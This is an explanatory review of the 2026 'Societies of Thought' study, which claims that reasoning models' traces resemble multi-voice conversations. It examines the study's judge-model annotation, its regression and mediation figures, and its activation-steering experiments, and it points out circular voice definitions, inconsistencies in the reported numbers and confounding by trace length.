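# The 2026 "Societies of Thought" Study and Theories of Collective Intelligence

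## What the study claims and how its argument runs

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Since late 2024 developers have trained some of these models to write out their working at length before they answer, and these models do much better on problems in mathematics, logic and science than models that answer more directly. Researchers still disagree about why the working helps. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues proposed that it helps partly because it resembles a conversation among people with differing views. It contains questions and answers, changes of approach, objections to proposals, and sometimes later passages that reconcile the two. They call such a text a "society of thought", a name close to Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", and compare it with collective intelligence,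 which is a group's ability to solve problems, as distinct from the abilities of its individual members.

If the comparison holds, decades of research on committees, juries and teams may help engineers understand and train these models; otherwise, "society" is a figure of speech for a style of writing the models happened to pick up.

### Authors and publication

Junsol Kim, Shiyang Lai, Nino Scherrer, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Evans wrote the paper and posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 15 January 2026. They are affiliated with Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre in New Mexico. Evans is a sociologist who studies science as a collective activity, and the paper reflects that interest. He gave a talk with the same title in Montreal on 10 March 2026. According to Samiei's *Social Reasoning and the Ecology of Thought* (2026),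 he started from the point that people almost never build understanding from scratch, because they constantly borrow and exchange explanations.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* is listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, which met in Seoul in July 2026. The listing has the same abstract as the January version and gives no track. The study was probably a workshop paper, because Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) omits it from the company's conference, position and journal-track papers but includes other work by Evans, Lai and Scherrer. Workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conference does.

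Google's publications site has a different abstract, which makes bolder claims and lists only three of the five authors. In this version of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Evans and Lai (2026) attribute over 60% of reasoning models' accuracy advantage to conversational behaviours and social roles. They add that training a model on example dialogues speeds up its later learning even when the dialogues end in wrong answers. The January abstract makes neither claim. It describes the behaviours as "together accounting for the accuracy advantage", without giving a percentage, and the discussion at the end of the preprint uses the more cautious phrase "a substantial portion". The preprint's main training experiment used only dialogues that reached the right answer. Google's version is undated and could be an earlier or later draft, so the 60% figure should not be treated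 as a January result.

### The models and the number puzzle

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably do what a user asks, so they train it further on requests and good replies to produce an instruction-tuned model. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an instruction-tuned model that its developers did not train to reason at length before answering.

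A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained further with reinforcement learning for correct answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and correct answers earn a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the kinds of text that led to rewards more probable. The text the model writes while working toward its answer is called the reasoning trace. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and so is QwQ-32B, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba.

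In its simplest form, this training rewards correct answers regardless of how the model reasons. So if traces become more conversational during training, conversational text may lead to correct answers more often, or it may accompany something else that does.

Kim and colleagues collected traces and answers from six models on 8,262 problems, ranging from logic puzzles to graduate-level science. They chose the models partly because four of them form two pairs, each descended from a single base model: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Any difference within a pair must therefore come from later training rather than size. The other two are instruction-tuned Llama models from Meta. All six belong to model families from early 2025 or before. The study covers none of the strongest public models of December 2026, which are Anthropic's Claude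 Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

One chemistry problem illustrates the study's contrast between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"* reports that DeepSeek-R1, partway through a multi-step synthesis, corrected an earlier step by writing "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3 worked through the same problem without stopping to question its steps and got it wrong.

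For their experiments the authors mostly used a simpler task, the Countdown puzzle, which resembles the numbers round of the British television game of that name. The solver receives a few numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. In the paper's example the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. One solution is

(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 8 × 4 = 32.

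No formula leads straight to it. Using all four numbers once each, there are 24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways of placing the brackets, which makes 7,680 expressions, though many are equivalent. A solver has to try combinations, see how far off they are and give up on the bad ones. Checking a proposed solution, by contrast, takes a moment, which makes the puzzle convenient for reinforcement learning. (The example is easier than it looks. 25 + 3 + 4 also makes 32, and while the authors told the models to use no number twice, they did not tell them to use every number.)

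A trace for this puzzle might read, "30 minus 25 is 5, and 5 times 4 is 20. No, that is too low. What if the 3 goes in before multiplying? Then 8 times 4 is 32." This contains an objection, a change of approach, and a question with its answer. The same arithmetic could be written as a flat list of attempts, with no question or objection. The study's central issue is whether a model loses anything by writing the flat version.

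### Longer reasoning as the rival explanation

The usual explanation for the success of reasoning models is that they compute more before they answer. A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so a trace ten times as long involves about ten times as much calculation. The trace also serves as memory. Once it contains "30 − 25 = 5", every later step can use the 5. On this account, the conversational tone is incidental, and long traces contain more questions and more uses of "wait" simply because they contain more text.

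Kim and colleagues reject length as the full explanation but leave room for it to contribute, writing that better reasoning "emerges not from extended computation alone". They first support this statistically, by comparing models on the same problem and adjusting for the number of words in each trace. The reasoning models still show more conversational behaviour than their instruction-tuned counterparts.

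That answers half of the objection by showing that the behaviours are more than a by-product of having more text. It leaves open whether length produces the accuracy, because it compares only how often the behaviours occur. To settle that, a researcher has to change how conversational the traces are, control for any change in their length, and see whether accuracy changes.

### The argument in five steps

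The authors do not number their premises, but the argument can be set out like this:

1. Groups whose members differ and argue can reason better than individuals.
2. Individuals reason better when they simulate several viewpoints.
3. The traces of reasoning models have the form of an exchange among several viewpoints.
4. That form helps to cause the better answers.
5. Therefore reasoning models are a computational parallel to collective intelligence in human groups.

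Kim and colleagues take the first two premises, which concern people, from earlier work. The Decoder notes that their sources include Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, whose book *The Enigma of Reason* treats human reasoning as social in its evolutionary origin, and the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who saw thought as an internalised conversation. These theories concern the origin and nature of reasoning, but Premise 1 is a claim about performance, so testing it requires experiments that give the same problems to groups and to people working alone. A good experiment would also include people who never talk and whose separate answers are combined by majority vote, since several people may do better than one even without discussion. The premise is also limited by the word "can", and Kim and colleagues claim an advantage for diversity only when it is "systematically structured". The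 evidence therefore has to identify the conditions under which groups do well, and a few bad committees would not refute the premise.

Premise 2 extends the argument from groups to a single author. Without it, a critic could accept the claims about committees and still point out that a trace comes from one model. The right evidence for this premise is an experiment in which some people consider a problem from a second viewpoint while others spend the same time thinking about it again. Without the second group, any benefit may be due to the extra time, which is the earlier objection about length applied to people.

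Premise 3 is a descriptive claim about the models. Supporting it requires a definition of each behaviour, a way of counting, and some assurance that the counts do not merely reflect the habits of whoever does the counting. For most of this work, the study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge model, a language model that labels other models' text. It compared samples of Gemini's labels with those of a second model and of human raters. Good agreement would show that the traces resemble conversations, but not that the resemblance has any effect.

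Premise 4 addresses this, and it is the hardest to support because it is causal. Conversational traces and right answers could occur together without being connected, since reinforcement learning might improve a model's calculation and loosen its style at the same time. Testing the premise therefore requires intervention, which the study attempted in two ways. The researchers steered a model by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations while it wrote, and in one such experiment accuracy on Countdown roughly doubled. They also trained small models on dialogues or on monologues about the same problems and compared how fast each went on to learn. Besides length, the results have to rule out the possibility that the benefit comes entirely from checking results and going back from dead ends, and that "wait, that can't be right" is just how people, and models trained on their writing,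 tend to phrase such steps.

Even if all four premises are true, they support the conclusion only by analogy, and the strength of that analogy depends on whether traces succeed for the same reason that groups do. Members of a committee bring separate knowledge and make partly separate mistakes, so one of them can notice what another has missed. The voices in a trace (the distinct perspectives that the judge model identifies) all come from a single network, and each continues a text that already contains everything generated so far. Kim and colleagues address this difficulty by measuring how far the voices differ in apparent personality and expertise. Those measurements matter more to the conclusion than the count of questions and objections, because a conversation among people who all know the same things and make the same errors would be a poor model of collective intelligence.

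### What the authors leave undecided

A conversational trace has two possible readings. The model may be simulating several characters who discuss the problem, or it may be a single computational mind imagining a discussion, as a person rehearses an argument before a difficult meeting. Kim and colleagues write that their goal is "not to take sides" between these readings. They also doubt that the distinction is sharp, because some theories of cognition hold that an individual mind itself develops out of simulated exchanges with others.

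Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, went further than some other readers. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), he concluded from this and other findings that "LLMs are becoming alive". He explained that he meant a model must simulate a world containing other perspectives, and even other minds, to solve hard problems. This is a much milder claim than the phrase suggests. It concerns what a model represents internally, and the study has some evidence on that. The authors measured text, internal activations and correct answers, none of which can show whether a model is alive.

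The study offers two readings of the trace, as a group's discussion or as one mind's imagining of it. It leaves out a more deflationary reading, that the trace may be only text in which useful steps of search are worded as conversation. This reading is compatible with premise 3, but it conflicts with premise 4 if the wording itself makes no difference. The experiments therefore have to show more than that traces sound like people talking.

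Whether the traces show a simulated group or a single mind imagining one matters more to the conclusion than to premises 3 and 4, for which it makes little difference because the traces and experimental results would look the same either way. If one mind is imagining the exchange, the closest human counterpart is a person thinking a problem through from several sides. The parallel with collective intelligence is then indirect, because it depends on how much of a real group's advantage remains when one thinker supplies all the members.

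## What counts as a separate voice in one model's reasoning

Kim and colleagues made two kinds of measurement to show that a reasoning trace has the form of a conversation. They counted conversational moves, such as questions and objections, and they estimated how many voices each trace contains and how much those voices differ. The counts are fairly convincing, but the voice estimates are harder to defend because the instructions for finding voices come close to treating any self-correction as a new speaker.

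### Four behaviours and twelve roles

The study counts four conversational behaviours:

- *Question and answer*: a question that the trace later answers.
- *Perspective shift*: a move to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- *Conflict of perspectives*: disagreement with another perspective, or correction of it, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- *Reconciliation*: the joining of conflicting views into one, as in "So perhaps both are true if".

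Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge model, received these definitions with each trace and returned a count for each behaviour.

DeepSeek-R1's trace on the chemistry problem contains all four behaviors. The problem is to count the chemically distinct hydrogen atoms in the final product of a four-step synthesis. The question "Norbornadiene as a dienophile?" is answered immediately, and "Upon second thought" introduces a new approach. The remark that the starting compound is "not benzene" counts as conflict. Reconciliation comes later, with the conclusion that the compound could still form the same reactive intermediate even though it is not benzene.

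For a finer description, the authors used categories that the American sociologist Robert Bales published in 1950 for recording what people do in small groups. His twelve roles fall into four groups. The phrases on the right come from turns in the chemistry trace that the judge gave a label from the same row.

| Group | Roles | Phrase from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | for orientation (information), for an opinion, for a suggestion | "which is a dienophile or diene?" |
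| Giving | orientation, an opinion, a suggestion | "Let's sketch it." |
| Positive | agreement, solidarity, release of tension | "Yes, that makes sense." |
| Negative | disagreement, tension (including uncertainty), antagonism | "might be a misnomer" |

Only seven of the twelve roles occur in the annotated part of this trace. The judge found no solidarity, antagonism or release of tension, and no requests for opinions or suggestions. The study's "negative emotional roles" are, in this case, corrections and expressions of doubt.

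In the second annotated DeepSeek-R1 trace, the task was to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." The judge marked antagonism in several turns that contain little more than a draft, such as "I hurled my hatred into the fiery blaze." No voice in those turns is hostile to any other, so the judge seems to have scored the hatred in the sentence itself.

### How far the raters agree

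Kim and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of a human rater and a second model, GPT-5.2, using intraclass correlations, where 1 means that two raters' counts rise and fall together perfectly. Gemini's agreement with the human rater was 0.86 for conflict, 0.74 for perspective shift, 0.66 for reconciliation and 0.63 for question and answer. For Bales's four groups, it ranged from 0.67 for giving to 0.87 for the positive roles. GPT-5.2 agreed with Gemini more closely than the human did on all four behaviours, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.91.

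These are respectable figures for a task that needs interpretation, and they show that different readers can apply the definitions in much the same way. They do not establish how many conflicts a trace contains, because this version of the statistic ignores constant differences between raters, such as a judge always finding three more conflicts than the human.

The annotated examples suggest that the absolute counts are imprecise. When the judge labelled the chemistry trace turn by turn, it recorded more than thirty conflicts of perspective in the part the paper reproduces, but only four disagreements. When it read whole traces for graduate-level science problems, it averaged about six conflicts per trace. The count therefore seems to depend heavily on how much text the judge reads at once. Small differences in wording also affect the labels. The judge did not mark "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene,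 not benzene" as a disagreement, but it did mark a near repetition of that sentence some turns later.

Noise of this sort matters less for a comparison between models, provided that the judge treats every model's traces alike.

### What separates the reasoning models

The six models' attempts at the 8,262 problems gave 49,572 traces. The authors told the instruction-tuned models to write out their steps as well, so that there was a trace to compare. They then fitted this regression for each behaviour:

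Yᵢⱼ = Σₘ βₘ Modelₘ,ᵢⱼ + γ log(Lenᵢⱼ) + α + μᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here Y is 1 if trace j on problem i shows the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. Len is the number of words in the trace. The term μᵢ gives each problem its own baseline, so an unusually hard or oddly phrased problem cannot bias the comparison between models. α is a constant and ε is the error term. The quantity of interest is β, the difference in the probability that Y is 1 between a given model and its instruction-tuned counterpart on the same problem at the same length.

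| Behaviour or role | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +0.345 | +0.459 |
| Perspective shift | +0.213 | +0.378 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +0.012 (p = 0.127) | +0.293 |
| Reconciliation | +0.191 | +0.344 |
| Asking | +0.189 | +0.200 |
| Giving | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| Positive roles | +0.278 | +0.312 |
| Negative roles | +0.162 | +0.450 |

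The top left figure means that DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer questions more than once. Most of the differences are large, and there are too many traces for chance to explain them. QwQ-32B shows all four conversational behaviours more often than its counterpart.

DeepSeek-R1 does not show clearly more conflict than DeepSeek-V3. The estimated difference is about one percentage point, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to just under three points. DeepSeek-R1's traces contain plenty of conflict, but no more than the regression predicts for traces of their length. This weakens the comparison with a society, because conflict is the behaviour closest to debate. DeepSeek-R1 does ask more questions, change approach more often and reconcile more. Only QwQ-32B also shows more conflict after accounting for length.

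The regression's adjustment for length assumes that length affects the probability of a behaviour in the same way for all six models. This is a weakness because reasoning models write much longer traces, and where two models' traces barely overlap in length, the estimate depends on that assumption. *A Closer Look at the "Societies of Thought" Paper*, an independent review posted online, reports that the effects appeared both with and without the adjustment, so the adjustment probably did not create the differences, though their exact size remains uncertain.

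The study also measures whether a trace combines complementary roles, as a conversation would. It uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of traces with both roles divided by the number with at least one. For asking and giving, DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.222 higher than its counterpart and QwQ-32B 0.284 higher. Almost every trace gives information, so this result largely repeats the finding about asking. The figures for positive and negative roles match those for asking almost digit for digit, which looks like a copying error, so they can't support any conclusion.

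Harder problems tend to produce more conversation. DeepSeek-R1's traces average about six conflicts on graduate-level science and half a conflict on Boolean expressions, which are short exercises in true-and-false logic. These are raw counts, so longer traces on harder problems probably account for part of the gap. The pattern also has exceptions. The paper's text cites basic logical deduction as a simple task with minimal dialogue, but its table lists 3.1 conflicts per trace for that task, compared with 2.1 for problems about logical fallacies, which the judge rated much harder.

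### How the judge finds voices

One speaker could make all of these moves, since a person working alone can ask a question and answer it. To identify separate speakers, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini a different prompt, which told it to work out how many "perspectives" a trace contains and describe each one.

In the chemistry trace, it found five voices. One plans and carries out the steps, one recalls similar reactions, one tries to picture the molecules, one sceptically checks earlier assumptions, and one weighs the multiple-choice options and decides under uncertainty. In the sentence-rewriting trace, it found seven, including one that generates alternatives and one that guards the original meaning. It found one voice in each of DeepSeek-V3's traces on the same two tasks.

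The paper shows the overall distribution only as a chart. From that chart, *A Closer Look* estimates an average of 2.9 voices per trace for the reasoning models and 1.4 for the others.

The judge then scored each voice's personality by answering a ten-item questionnaire as if it were that voice, rating statements such as "tends to find fault with others" on a five-point scale. Psychologists use this questionnaire to score people on the "Big Five" traits, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The score for each trait is the average of two items, with the scale reversed for items that describe the opposite of the trait.

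For each trait the study measures diversity as the standard deviation of the scores within one trace:

Pⱼ = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ (vᵢⱼ − v̄ⱼ)² ]

N is the number of voices, vᵢⱼ is the score of voice i on trait j, and v̄ⱼ is the average over the voices. The five voices in the chemistry trace score 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3 for agreeableness, so the average is 3 and

P = √[ (1 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 0) / 5 ] = √1.2 ≈ 1.10.

A trace with one voice scores zero by definition.

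The study measures diversity of expertise in a similar way. The judge writes a short description of what each voice knows, and another model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The diversity measure is based on how far these lists are from their average.

Kim and colleagues compared the models again, adjusting for the number of voices. Diversity in neuroticism was higher by 0.567 in DeepSeek-R1 and by 0.825 in QwQ-32B than in their counterparts. For agreeableness the differences were 0.297 and 0.490, and for openness and extraversion they were positive but smaller. Expertise was also more diverse, by 0.179 and 0.250. Diversity in conscientiousness was lower, by 0.291 and 0.402, which means the voices in the reasoning models' traces are more uniformly diligent. The researchers liken this pattern to findings about successful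 human teams.

### What the personality scores may be measuring

The chemistry trace shows where such differences can come from. Its agreeableness diversity score of 1.10 depends mostly on one voice, the sceptical checker, which received the lowest rating. The other four voices scored 4, 4, 3 and 3, and without the checker diversity would fall to 0.5. One of the two agreeableness items is about finding fault with others, which is a checker's job. Likewise, the voice that struggles to picture the molecules received the highest rating for neuroticism, which the questionnaire measures through nervousness and the handling of stress.

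So the two traits with the largest increases are the ones that checking and expressing doubt would raise. A trace that mixes confident calculation with checking and hesitation will score as diverse in personality, whether or not it contains anything that should be called a personality. The measure may well reflect a real difference between models, but "more checking and more doubt" describes that difference at least as well as "more varied personalities".

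The study's second line of evidence does not depend on the questionnaire. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of components called features. Another model writes a description of each feature from the texts that activate it most. The researchers used these descriptions to class 5,455 of 32,768 features as related to personality and 15,436 as related to expertise. When they amplified a feature associated with surprise in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the model's reasoning traces on Countdown puzzles activated a wider range of both personality and expertise features, even after adjustment for trace length.

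The descriptions are too unreliable to be strong evidence. The paper's main text singles out three personality features that became more active. Two of them also appear in its list of expertise features, with identical activity figures but quite different descriptions. Feature 26139 is described as "social interaction and community engagement" in one list and as integers and their properties in the other. The second description is much more plausible for a model doing arithmetic. The experiment shows that the internal activity became more varied, but not whether the variety had anything to do with personality.

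Kim and colleagues also ran traces from four of the models through a smaller Llama model, and DeepSeek-R1's traces activated the widest range of its features. This is a second analysis of the text by another model, so it reveals little about what happened inside DeepSeek-R1 as it wrote.

### Testing the judge on human debates

The "Societies of Thought" study tested whether Gemini can recognise separate speakers by giving it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with two to eight participants. Each transcript was a single block of text with the speaker labels removed. Gemini's estimates had a rank correlation with the true numbers of 0.86 for speakers and 0.89 for turns.

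It was less accurate at deciding who said what, attributing 82% of the text correctly with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. Its accuracy is 73% when weighted to match the numbers of voices in the models' traces. The diversity of expertise it inferred correlated at 0.55 with diversity in the debaters' published biographies. Kim and colleagues report no comparable test of the personality scores, so *A Closer Look* treats those as interesting but not definitive.

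The rewriting trace shows one way attribution can fail. The study assigns a long turn to a single voice, but that turn repeats a passage that the preceding rows divide among five voices. The judge had to mark the start of every turn by copying its first ten words. Two turns in this trace begin with the same ten words, so the program probably matched the wrong one. Such an error would not change the number of voices, but it adds to the doubt about which voice said what.

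The debate test shows that Gemini can estimate the number of speakers when there are at least two. The validation includes no single-author text, so it cannot show how often Gemini finds several speakers in a text by one author, which is the important error for this study. *A Closer Look* is therefore too generous when it calls the test strong validation of the judge's ability to identify perspectives.

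Gemini sometimes reports only one voice, as it did for DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek-V3's chemistry trace is a numbered list that never revises an earlier step. A harder control would be writing in which one person visibly changes course, such as a mathematician's rough notes, an annotated exam script or a transcript of someone solving a puzzle aloud. If Gemini found one voice in those and three in a reasoning model's trace, the case that the trace contains separate voices would be much stronger.

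### One author who changes course

The judge would probably find several perspectives. The prompt defines a perspective as "a distinct cognitive perspective or reasoning role". The signs it lists include words such as "wait", "but", "actually" and "let me check", as well as corrections, movement between subproblems, and shifts from calculation to verification or summary. The judge is instructed to treat "each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives".

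Suppose a mathematician writes, "Try n = 3. That gives 14. Wait, I dropped a sign. Let me check: it should be 8. So the pattern fails." Under the prompt's list, this passage contains a calculator, a critic and perhaps a summariser. Even the study's own example of a monologue, written for a later training experiment, shifts from calculation to verification when it ends with "Let me verify" and repeats the sum.

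The objection is that the argument is circular. Reasoning models check their work and abandon failed approaches more often than other models do. If the definition of a new voice includes checking and changing course, these models will automatically have more voices, and the finding is not independent evidence that their reasoning is social.

The conversational behaviours have a milder form of the same problem. The definition of conflict requires "another perspective", but the judge labelled a conflict in the first turn of the chemistry trace, before any other voice had appeared. In DeepSeek-V3's rewriting trace, the judge identified only one voice but still labelled two perspective shifts, a conflict and a reconciliation.

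A Countdown trace from the training experiments shows the overlap. One turn consists of four attempted sums, each followed by a remark that the result is not 14. The judge reasonably counted four verifications, but it also counted four questions with answers, four perspective shifts and four conflicts of perspective, although the turn contains no question marks. It assigned the next turn to a second voice, and that entire turn is "None of these combinations seem to solve the problem." The paper treats "we" in this trace as two personas recognising that they belong together, but mathematicians writing alone often use "we" too.

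The authors could reply that they define a society of thought as text that *simulates* an exchange among perspectives, so a voice need only be a role in the text, with no separate speaker behind it. And if thought is an internalised conversation, as Bakhtin held, then finding three voices in the mathematician's notes is not an objection to their definition, because careful thinking is a conversation among voices.

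The reply is consistent, but it makes the finding much less interesting. If all careful reasoning counts as a society, saying that reasoning models produce societies of thought adds little to saying that they reason carefully.

### Voices or stages

The same shifts in a trace can also be described as the work of a single thinker. In 1985 Alan Schoenfeld, who studied how people solve mathematical problems, divided the work into episodes such as reading, analysing, planning, exploring, carrying out the plan and verifying. The voices in the chemistry trace fit this scheme closely. The planner makes the plan and carries it out, the sceptic verifies, and the last voice monitors progress and settles on an answer.

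In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) turned eight such episodes into "personas" and looked for them inside four models, three of them reasoning models. For each persona, they prompted a model to act the part and then to avoid it, and took the difference in average internal activity between the two as that persona's direction. They then had another language model label each paragraph of a trace with the persona it expressed, and tested whether the matching direction was the most active at that point.

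The match was weak. The score averages one divided by the rank of the correct persona, so 1 would be perfect, and random ranking gives 0.34. The models' internal activity scored between 0.35 and 0.54. A cruder method, ranking the personas by how common their labels were, scored between 0.49 and 0.59, and the internal measure beat it in only two of the four models. The eight directions also overlapped a good deal. Those for solving and verifying were among the closest pairs, even though a judge following Kim and colleagues' prompt would assign these activities to different voices.

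This work is related but is not a replication. The researchers chose the personas in advance and used smaller models, and the overlap may partly reflect how they extracted the directions. Giving each paragraph a single label is also crude when a paragraph contains both solving and checking. Still, the result is evidence against the simple reading that the voices a judge identifies in the text correspond to separate parts working inside the model. Herrmann and colleagues state that their term "polylogue" does not imply discrete agents or voices.

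No one appears to have repeated the original voice count with a different judge or a stricter prompt. *A Closer Look* accepts that the study measures something real but doubts that anyone knows exactly what. One of the explanations it finds consistent with the evidence is that a model combines competing hypotheses in a way that only looks like conversation.

The apparent personalities could also come from the model's training data. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, describes traces with expressions of frustration such as "brain fart", talk of cutting corners such as "wing it", and self-congratulation such as "nailed it". It offers the untested hypothesis that the model picked these up from internet forums in its training data. If so, some of the neuroticism that a judge finds in a trace comes from posts by people struggling with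 their homework.

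## Whether conversational reasoning causes better answers

Counting the questions, objections and voices in a trace cannot show whether they improve the answer. To look for a causal role, Kim and colleagues trained small models on dialogues, statistically estimated how much of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage each behaviour accounted for, and altered a small model's internal activity as it solved Countdown puzzles.

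The statistical analysis is weak evidence that debate produces the advantage. The intervention is better evidence because it raised accuracy, but it changed several things at once and probably made the traces much longer.

### Dividing up the accuracy advantage

Suppose reasoning models ask four more questions per trace than other models, and each extra question goes with a one-point higher chance of a right answer. Questions could then account for four points of the reasoning models' advantage. A mediation analysis does this sum for many behaviours at once. Kim and colleagues used a path model, which is a set of linked regressions in which the outcome of one can be a predictor in the next:

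Bₖ = λₖR + error

Cₘ = φₘR + Σₖ ψₘₖBₖ + error

Correct = βR + Σₖ δₖBₖ + Σₘ θₘCₘ + β_L log(length) + error

R is 1 if DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B generated the trace and 0 if one of the four instruction-tuned models did. The Bs are counts of the four conversational behaviours and the four groups of Bales roles. The Cs are counts of four cognitive behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. The product λₖδₖ is the part of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage that runs through behaviour k alone, and λₖψₘₖθₘ is the part that runs through behaviour k and then cognitive behaviour m. The "direct effect", β, is the part that the measured behaviours don't account for.

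The study's table of estimates gives these products:

| Behaviour or role | Extra instances per trace (λ) | Change in accuracy per instance (δ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive roles | 4.017 | 0.020 | +0.080 |
| Question and answer | 4.013 | 0.009 | +0.036 |
| Asking | 3.276 | 0.001 | +0.003 |
| Reconciliation | 1.748 | 0.001 | +0.002 |
| Negative roles | 9.177 | −0.001 | −0.009 |
| Conflict of perspectives | 2.764 | −0.006 | −0.017 |
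| Perspective shift | 3.273 | −0.006 | −0.020 |
| Giving | 46.810 | 0.000 | between 0 and −0.023 |

The last product is a range because λ is so large that the rounding of δ matters.

Positive roles contribute about as much as the whole social pathway, which Kim and colleagues put at 0.07. The other seven rows sum to slightly less than zero. Conflict and perspective shifts, the behaviours most like a debate, have small negative associations with accuracy, and reconciliation's is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The social pathway in this model therefore consists of agreement and questions, with very little argument.

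Agreement is also the behaviour most likely to result from success. About nine in ten of the positive moves in the reasoning models' traces are agreement, as in "Yes, that makes sense". Models tend to write such a remark just after reaching a result that checks out. The regression cannot show whether the agreement helped the model find the answer or the answer prompted the agreement.

This is a general limit of path models. The researcher chooses the direction of the arrows, and the estimates are causal only if those directions are right and nothing unmeasured affects both the behaviour and the accuracy. Comparing traces on the same problem removes differences in difficulty, but not differences in luck. A model that happens to find a good approach early will write fewer objections and be right more often, while one that is stuck will keep switching approaches. The negative figures for conflict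 and perspective shifts therefore do not show that these behaviours are harmful.

### Length and an inconsistency in the figures

The path model adjusts for length only in the equation for accuracy, not in the equations for the behaviours, so longer traces will contain more questions, objections and agreement. That explains why reasoning models give information 46.8 more times per trace in this analysis, although at equal length they are slightly less likely than their counterparts to do so repeatedly. Likewise, the path model uses the full unadjusted difference in conflict between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, although R1's higher level of conflict nearly disappeared after adjusting for length. A good part of the λ column therefore reflects differences in length.

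The comparison group is also a problem because it includes all four instruction-tuned models, the smallest of which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Some of the accuracy gap must come from size, and the statistical model has no term for that.

Kim and colleagues also give two values for the direct effect, 0.06 in the text and 0.253 in the table. The total effect given in the text is 0.26, but its components add up to 0.14: 0.06 direct, 0.07 through social behaviours, 0.01 through social and then cognitive behaviours, and nothing through cognitive behaviours alone. With the table's value, the sum is about 0.33. Social behaviours account for 0.08 of that, or 24%, which agrees with the figure caption's "more than 20%". With the text's value, their share would be 57%, close to the "over 60%" in the undated abstract on Google's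 publications site.

The paper does not explain the difference, but the smaller direct effect may come from an analysis that omits length. The coefficient on log length is −0.134, so on the same problem, other things being equal, a trace four times as long has a probability of being right that is 0.134 × ln 4 ≈ 0.19 lower. If reasoning traces are about four times as long as the others, omitting length would reduce the direct effect from 0.253 to roughly 0.06. In that case, 24% would be the behaviours' share of the advantage the reasoning models would have at equal length, and 57% their share of the advantage the models actually have. If the table is right, the behaviours account for only about a quarter of the modelled advantage, so the January abstract's claim that together they account for the advantage is too strong.

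### How steering works

An experiment avoids the problem of reverse causation because the researcher makes the change before the model answers. Kim and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output. To steer it, they needed a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to a feature of conversation.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of this model passes on a list of 4,096 numbers, called h. Single numbers in the list seldom have a clear meaning. The sparse autoencoder that supplied the personality and expertise features rewrites the list as a sum of more meaningful parts:

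h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₃₂₇₆₈d₃₂₇₆₈

Each d is a fixed direction, a list of 4,096 numbers, and each f is the strength of the corresponding feature at the current token. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h accurately and penalised for using many features at once, so nearly all the fs are zero at any given token.

For every feature, Kim and colleagues collected about fifty passages in which it was strongly active and had a judge model decide which passages came from conversations. They kept features that had more than half their passages from conversations and tended to activate within the first four tokens of a sentence. From these they picked feature 30939, which responds to words such as "Oh!" and which another judge model summarised as a marker of "surprise, realization, or acknowledgment". Conversations supplied 65.7% of its passages, a share in the top 1% of all features. The feature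 is active on only about one token in 6,000.

Steering adds the feature's direction to the activations at layer 15 every time the model writes a token:

h′ = h + s·d

A positive strength s pushes the model toward the feature, and a negative s pushes it away. Neither changes the model's trained parameters. "Societies of Thought" tested strengths from −15 to +15 and dropped the two extremes because accuracy fell there. It then ran the model on 1,024 Countdown puzzles.

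| | s = −10 | s = 0 | s = +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 27.1% | 54.8% |
| Question and answer, change per trace | −0.83 | – | +2.20 |
| Perspective shift | −0.97 | – | +1.16 |
| Conflict of perspectives | −1.35 | – | +1.06 |
| Reconciliation | −0.05 | – | +0.42 |
| Verification | −2.30 | – | +5.82 |

The changes in the four conversational behaviours are adjusted for trace length and those in verification are not.

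Adding one direction doubled accuracy, and the experiment used too many puzzles for chance to explain the improvement. The direction caused it, but it is much less clear that conversation did, because the direction had many effects and the experiment does not separate them.

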